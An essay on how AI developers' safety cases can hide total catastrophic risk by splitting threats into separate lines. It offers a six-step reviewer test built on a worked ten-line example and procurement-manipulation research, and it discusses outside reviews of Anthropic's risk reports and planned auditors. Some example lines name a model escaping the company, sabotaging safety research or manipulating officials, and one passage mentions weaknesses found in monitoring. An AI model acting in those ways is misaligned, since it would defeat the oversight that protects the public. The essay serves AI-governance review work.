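METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report, in which Anthropic devotes only about five pages to automated research and rates the risk "very low". After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating. The rating could still be correct, so this isn't a finding that the risk was higher.

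A METR staff member also tested the monitoring described in the August report. According to thezvi, the tester found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Each of these exercises covered only one part of Anthropic's case.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report and gave it access to internal messages and documents. The review called the section it assessed candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but the disclosure is evidence that the final rating was a judgement and didn't simply follow from the formula.

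No published outside review appears to cover the total risk across all the threats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of a whole report, but it hadn't requested one for the August report when it was published. Anthropic's policy requires a full review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, so the wording of that threshold affects when outsiders get to see everything.

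Even a full review could fail to assess the total risk. The policy asks reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk, but it also lets Anthropic divide the report among several reviewers by subject, as long as at least one of them sees each section. A biologist could then approve the weapons section and a machine-learning researcher the misalignment section, without either having seen enough of the report to judge the two risks together.

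## How a reviewer can test a safety case for splitting

A reviewer can check a safety case for splitting in six steps. Engineers, regulators or economists already use most of them, but combining them in this sequence and applying them to AI is new, so nobody knows how often the test would raise false alarms.

| Step | What it detects | Documents needed | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the total | A high total behind passing lines | Every estimate, with its range and period | Established for nuclear plants and chemical sites |
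| 2. Merge related lines and judge them again | One threat listed as several | The actor, cause, safeguard and final harm for each line | Established in environmental and air-pollution law; merging by safeguard is adapted here |
| 3. Check the level of detail and the final harm | A catastrophe described as a minor fault | Diagrams or notes that trace each line to its worst outcome | Adapted from Clemens's advice to engineers |
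| 4. Compare versions | Threats that the developer moved, dropped or redefined | Earlier lists, drafts, category definitions and change records | Keeping records is established; using them to find splitting is adapted here |
| 5. Require a residual line | Risk from pathways nobody listed | Records of incidents and of the search for other pathways | Adapted from fault trees; Anthropic's reports have a similar entry |
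| 6. Look for estimates just below the limit | Estimates or divisions chosen to pass | Estimates from many cases | Established in economics, but only for large numbers of cases |

### A ten-line case

Suppose a developer limits each line to a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe. Its safety case for a new model has ten lines, and all of them pass:

| Line | Threat | Worst outcome stated | Risk per year | Risk for the previous model |
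|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attackers use stolen passwords to shut down a national power grid | Catastrophe | 0.09% | 0.07% for lines 1 to 3 as one line |
| 2 | Attackers use unpatched software to shut it down | Catastrophe | 0.08% | |
| 3 | Attackers get in through a supplier and shut it down | Catastrophe | 0.09% | |
| 4 | An outsider steals the model and misuses it | Catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.03% for lines 4 and 5 as one line |
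| 5 | An employee steals the model and misuses it | Catastrophe | 0.01% | |
| 6 | A novice gets past a failed step in making a biological weapon | The novice saves time | 5% | 0.04% for "a novice makes a biological weapon" |
| 7 | Experts design a new pathogen | Catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 8 | The model copies itself out of the company | Catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 9 | The model sabotages safety research | Catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.02% |
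| 10 | Anything else | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Line 6 passes at 5% because the limit applies only to catastrophes. The previous list also had a line for the model manipulating officials into starting a war, at 0.05%. The developer has since moved that threat to a list of research topics, which has no risk limit.

### Rebuild the total

The nine lines that end in catastrophe add up to 0.38% a year, a figure that appears nowhere in the safety case. The reviewer can't fail the model just because this total is above the 0.1% limit, since the developer set that limit for single lines. The reviewer should use the limit on total risk in the developer's framework if there is one, and otherwise report the total and ask how high a total the developer would accept.

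When a safety case has only verbal ratings, the reviewer has to ask what range of risk each label covers and add up the ranges. The total will still have a wide range, but the developer can't assume that nine threats rated "very low" add up to a "very low" total.

The estimates also have to cover the same period and the same stages of the model's development and use. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to write a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at another. A total that covers only the public release would leave out anything the model might do inside the company beforehand.

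The sum may also be too high, either because experts estimated the parts of a threat separately or because lines overlap. For instance, lines 1 and 4 might both include an attack on the power grid by someone who stole the model.

### Merge related lines

Next, the reviewer groups lines that share an actor, a cause, a safeguard or a final harm. Lines 1 to 3 involve the same attackers, model safeguards and blackout, and differ only in how the attackers get in. Together they come to 0.26%, well over the limit.

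The developer's best reply is that the three lines overlap, since an attacker might use a stolen password to get into a supplier. The combined risk could then be anywhere from 0.09%, the largest single line, to 0.26%. The combined risk would pass only if the lines overlapped almost completely, which the developer would have to show.

The reviewer can also ask experts who haven't seen the list to estimate the grid threat as a whole. If they put it at 0.15%, the way the developer divided the threat probably accounts for some of the 0.26%, but the threat still exceeds its risk limit.

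Lines 4 and 5 are a harmless split of the threat of theft. They add up to 0.03%, so the threat passes whether or not the developer divides it. The developer also has a good reason to divide it, because network security keeps outsiders out while background checks and limited access help against employees.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) automated a similar search in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*. They flagged likely splits among Colombian government contracts from 2018 to early 2024 by looking for contracts from the same buyer with a similar type, date, value and duration. A reviewer could likewise flag lines that share a final harm, have similar estimates and were added to the list in the same revision. This would catch the three grid lines, but it would also flag some threats that really are separate, just as a buyer may need two similar contracts in the same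 month.

Lines 8 and 9 both depend on the company's monitoring of the model. Their sum is only 0.05%, so merging them does not by itself change the result. The reviewer should also ask what each estimate would be if the monitoring failed, because a single failure would make both kinds of harm more likely.

### Check the level of detail and the final harm

Clemens advised asking whether the level of detail suits the structure of the system. The example's list is uneven, because the developer divides attacks on the grid by method of entry but puts every way of designing a new pathogen in one line. The developer may have a good reason for this, such as knowing more about cyberattacks, but should be able to explain it. *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), from the Ministry of Defence's procurement organisation, DE&S, makes justifying the chosen approach to risk an essential part of the safety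 case for British military projects.

Line 6 has a more serious problem, because it stops before the catastrophe. To restore the final harm, the reviewer asks what happens after the novice gets past the failed step. Suppose the novice then has a 2% chance of finishing the weapon, and a finished weapon has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe:

5% × 2% × 50% = 0.05% a year

The restored line passes, but it raises the total from 0.38% to 0.43%. The true total may be higher, because the model could also help with other steps.

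This check can mislead if the reviewer traces every threat to its worst imaginable outcome. Almost any help with biology could contribute to a weapon. Engineers therefore use the worst *credible* outcome, though people can disagree about what is credible.

### Compare versions

The reviewer should trace every line in the previous list to a line in the new one, or to a written reason for its removal. Safety engineers already keep a suitable record, called a hazard log. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a way for an organisation to track the hazards it must deal with, sometimes linked to a system that assigns actions for reducing each one. An AI developer's log would also need to record when each line was divided, merged or moved, who decided this, and what the estimates were at the time.

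In the example, this comparison shows that the new safety case no longer lists the threat of a manipulated war. Unless the developer can show that the new model is less dangerous in this respect, the reviewer should restore the line at its old value of 0.05%. The total is then 0.48%, nearly double the previous model's 0.25%, even though every line in the new safety case is within its limit.

The comparison also shows that the developer split the grid threat just as its risk rose above the limit. That isn't proof of intent.

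A reviewer should compare definitions in the same way as lines. A developer could keep the same list but raise the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe, or narrow a category so that some of its pathways no longer fall under any category. Not every change is suspicious. For example, Anthropic had a clear reason for dropping two pathways in April 2026.

A developer's first safety case has no earlier version to compare it with. A developer who expects this comparison could also divide its threats finely from the start. The reviewer would then have to rely on merging related lines.

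### Require a residual line

Line 10 covers everything the developer didn't list. It differs from what safety engineers call residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from listed hazards.

The residual line is 0.01%, only about 2% of the new total. It hasn't changed since the previous model, even though the risk from the listed pathways has nearly doubled. The fault-tree experiments are another reason to question such a small figure.

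A reviewer could check how often past incidents happened in ways that weren't on the list. Suppose the company had ten serious incidents or near misses since the last safety case, and three happened in unlisted ways. If unlisted pathways also made up 30% of the total risk, line 10 would be about 0.20%, which exceeds its own limit, and the total would be about 0.67%.

That calculation is rough because near misses may follow different pathways from catastrophes, and ten incidents are too few for a reliable percentage. It is more useful for questioning a tiny residual line than for estimating the right figure. The reviewer also has to check that the developer hasn't put a known threat in the residual line to avoid naming it.

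### Look for estimates just below the limit

The three grid lines are at 0.08% or 0.09%, just under the limit, while no other catastrophic line is above 0.03%. In fields with many cases, economists use clusters like this to detect when people adjust their behaviour to a limit.

#### Czech contracts

Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform of July 2006. Before the reform, public bodies had to hold auctions open to any contractor. Afterwards, they could limit bidding to five or more firms of their choice if they expected the contract to be worth less than a set limit. The limit for construction was 20 million koruna, about $1 million. The public bodies estimated the value themselves, using cost standards that nobody enforced.

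Palguta (2016), a thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, gives the details. The data cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. The researchers sorted construction contracts signed after the reform into steps of 250,000 koruna and counted how many fell in each step. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the 750,000 koruna just below the limit. The curve predicted how many contracts would have been in that range without the limit. There were far more, and the same method found an excess for goods and services:

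| Type of contract | Contracts | Excess just below the limit | Excess as a share of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 8,830 | 581 | 6.6% |
| Services | 6,357 | 501 | 7.9% |
| Goods | 5,228 | 282 | 5.4% |

Relative to the curve's prediction, the excess was largest for construction and smallest for goods. One likely reason is that anyone can look up the price of computer hardware, while the right price for a building or for consulting is harder to check. The probability of an AI catastrophe is even harder to check than those prices.

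A smooth curve can be misleading here because officials like round numbers, so some contracts might have clustered near 20 million koruna even without manipulation. The researchers therefore also compared the distribution of contract values before and after the reform, which gave lower estimates of manipulation.

They also found that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. This makes corruption a more plausible explanation, but contracts can cluster below a limit without it. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found clusters below similar limits in Italian public works, with mixed effects on price discounts and positive effects on other outcomes. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm to the outcomes they measured around the lower of two limits.

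#### Solar farms

Solar farms in England have clustered just below an approval threshold, and the pattern is obvious without a statistical test. A farm above 50 megawatts used to need approval from central government, which took more time and money than local approval. In December 2024 the trade body Solar Energy UK counted 174 farms, built or planned, at 49.9 megawatts and none between 50 and 99.9 (*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms*, 2024). For comparison, IPE Real Assets counts 1,844 ground-mounted solar projects that had won permission or were awaiting a decision between 2010 and 2024.

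The trade body stood to gain from a higher threshold, but the government accepted its explanation. A minister told Parliament that developers were "artificially capping their capacity", according to Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025). The order raised the threshold to 100 megawatts. Frankham's *6 months on* (2026) reports that many in the industry had called the empty range above 50 megawatts the "solar dead zone". Developers may now have a similar reason to cap projects at 99.9 megawatts.

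#### Shrinking or splitting

A cluster just below the limit doesn't show how the cases got there. A 49.9-megawatt solar farm might be a smaller version of a 60-megawatt plan, or half of a larger one. TLT's *Infrastructure planning blog 22* describes two cases where the High Court treated neighbouring solar schemes as separate because they didn't depend on each other, for example because each had its own grid connection. That reasoning resembles the independent utility test, and would probably keep the three grid lines separate too, because each way in can work without the others.

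Ivars and Olave Cruz tried to tell whether officials were reducing the value of contracts or splitting them. Reducing a contract's value leaves the number of contracts the same and creates a gap just above the limit, while splitting raises the number of contracts, and the original may have been far above the limit. They could also compare similar buyers with different limits, since the limits depend on a buyer's annual budget. In 2019, the lower limit was about $7,100 for one group and $11,000 for another. They concluded that officials mainly reduced the value of contracts near the lower limit, while splitting seemed more common near the higher one.

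An AI risk estimate of 0.09% could come from a split threat, an estimate that someone nudged downwards, or a real improvement. A team that adds safeguards only until a hazard passes will often end up just below the limit, with a safer system.

#### Why one safety case isn't enough

The example has only nine catastrophic lines. If each estimate in an honestly written list had a one-in-ten chance of falling between 0.08% and 0.1%, the probability that at least three of the nine would do so by luck would be about 5%. That is low enough to make three such estimates look suspicious, but the probability rises to about 26% if the chance for each estimate is one in five. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, because there are no large collections of AI safety cases to compare with.

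The calculation also assumes that the nine estimates are independent, but the same team probably made all three grid estimates. A reviewer who chooses the range after noticing the cluster will find suspicious patterns too often.

So the reviewer can use a cluster only as a reason to ask questions, such as how the team arrived at 0.09% and whether it had already divided the threat when it made the estimate. A regulator who collected hundreds of lines from many developers could run a proper test, especially if the developers had different limits.

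### Preventing splits

Making splitting useless would be better than searching for it afterwards. Three rules adapted to AI could help, though none has a record of success there.

One safeguard is to fix the threat list, the category definitions and the limits before the developer knows its test results. Feakins and colleagues say that safety management in other industries always begins with describing the system and identifying its hazards, and they criticise AI safety cases for mostly justifying a model after the company has built it. An AI developer could give an outsider a dated copy of its list before testing starts. In the example, the grid threat would then have stayed on one line and failed at 0.26%, and the threat of a manipulated war would have stayed on the list.

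A fixed list still has to allow additions, because tests may reveal new pathways. Even with a fixed list, a company that has tested five earlier models can guess which threats will be close to the limit and divide them in advance.

Another rule is to have an outsider write the list. The outsider has less to gain from a pass, but knows less about the model and may miss dangers that are obvious to its builders. A sensible compromise would be to have the outsider write the main categories and let the developer add to them but not remove any. The EU's Code of Practice does something similar by naming four risks that every signatory must assess, though it lets companies choose the scenarios within each risk. If the developer chooses and pays the outsider, it could look for one who tends to write convenient lists.

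The simplest rule is that lines made by splitting a threat must share its limit. If the three grid lines shared 0.1% equally, each would have a limit of about 0.033%, and all three would fail. The two theft lines would each have a limit of 0.05% and still pass, so an honest developer loses nothing by dividing that threat. The developer could also divide the limit unequally, as long as the parts added up to no more than 0.1%.

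The reviewer has to decide whether a new line in the safety case is part of an old threat. For example, the developer might argue that attacks through suppliers are newly discovered and deserve their own limit. A good default would be that any line leading to the same final harm shares the existing limit, unless the developer can justify an exception. Even with this default, genuinely new threats would increase the total permitted risk, so the developer would still need a limit on that total.

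A developer would also have less reason to split threats if each new line took a lot of work. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model of procurement, making the simplest type of auction more expensive to run encourages officials to reduce the value of a contract instead of splitting it. Requiring a full argument and separate evidence for every line might similarly discourage splitting in AI safety cases. But it would also discourage honest detail, and a developer might lower its estimates instead.

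### Three objections

The most common objection to adding up AI risks, that the total is guesswork, also applies to the individual lines. If the developer's estimates could be three times too low, the risk in line 1 could be 0.27%, and the developer has no good reason to pass it at 0.09%. A developer who trusts the estimates enough to pass each line can't dismiss their sum as meaningless. Errors in different lines may partly cancel out in the total, but a mistake that affects every line, such as too much faith in the monitoring, won't.

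The objection limits what a reviewer can conclude. In the example, the gap between 0.48% and the previous model's 0.25% may be smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. But a reviewer can still ask the developer to explain the difference. If the developer thinks a total would be misleading, it can publish a wide range or explain which estimates it doesn't trust.

Reviewers can also misuse merging. Every line in a safety case involves the same AI model, so a hostile reviewer could merge all of them, compare the total with the limit for one line, and fail almost any developer. To prevent this, reviewers should write down their rules for merging before they see the estimates, and report the result of each grouping separately. They can compare a merged line with a per-threat limit only if the developer would normally treat it as one threat. The grid lines clearly meet this condition, because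 the developer treated them as one threat in its previous safety case.

Developers can also misuse merging, especially with verbal ratings. A developer could combine one "moderate" threat with three "very low" ones and rate the group "low". The reviewer should therefore check merged lines as well as split ones, and keep the original estimates for both. Regrouping lines doesn't change the total risk unless the estimates change or the overlaps are handled differently.

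The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers see only what developers show them. A reviewer with only the final list of threats can recalculate the total risk and merge entries, but can't compare drafts the company didn't share. Access to non-public material can help, as it did in METR's review of Anthropic's February report. Reviewers can also ask for change records, separately interview the people who made the estimates, and publish a list of what the company refused to provide. None of this would reveal a split that a team agreed on in conversation before writing anything down.

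### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement follows an accord they signed with President Trump in September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the auditor's job is to assess whether a company's internal controls work. Those controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.

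In December the White House described the auditor's job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". Neither description specifically mentions assessing total risk. In the example, an auditor could confirm that the safeguards against attacks on the power grid work as intended without asking why the threat has three lines. A company could interpret "model safety" to include total risk, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't appear to require this.

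Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who can be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. If a company agreed on a narrow scope with its auditor, customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the problem is real. A company could also hire different auditors for different threats, much as Anthropic's policy lets it divide a report among reviewers.

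The timetable makes it harder to fix the scope early. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

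Other industries have more settled rules for reviewers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers Britain's major chemical sites, is part of a set that includes a general guide to assessing safety reports. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could write a similar guide for AI. Until then, a company could cover total risk in its auditor's contract. The contract would require the company to give the auditor every version of its threat list, and the auditor to publish an estimate of total risk or explain why the evidence doesn't support one.
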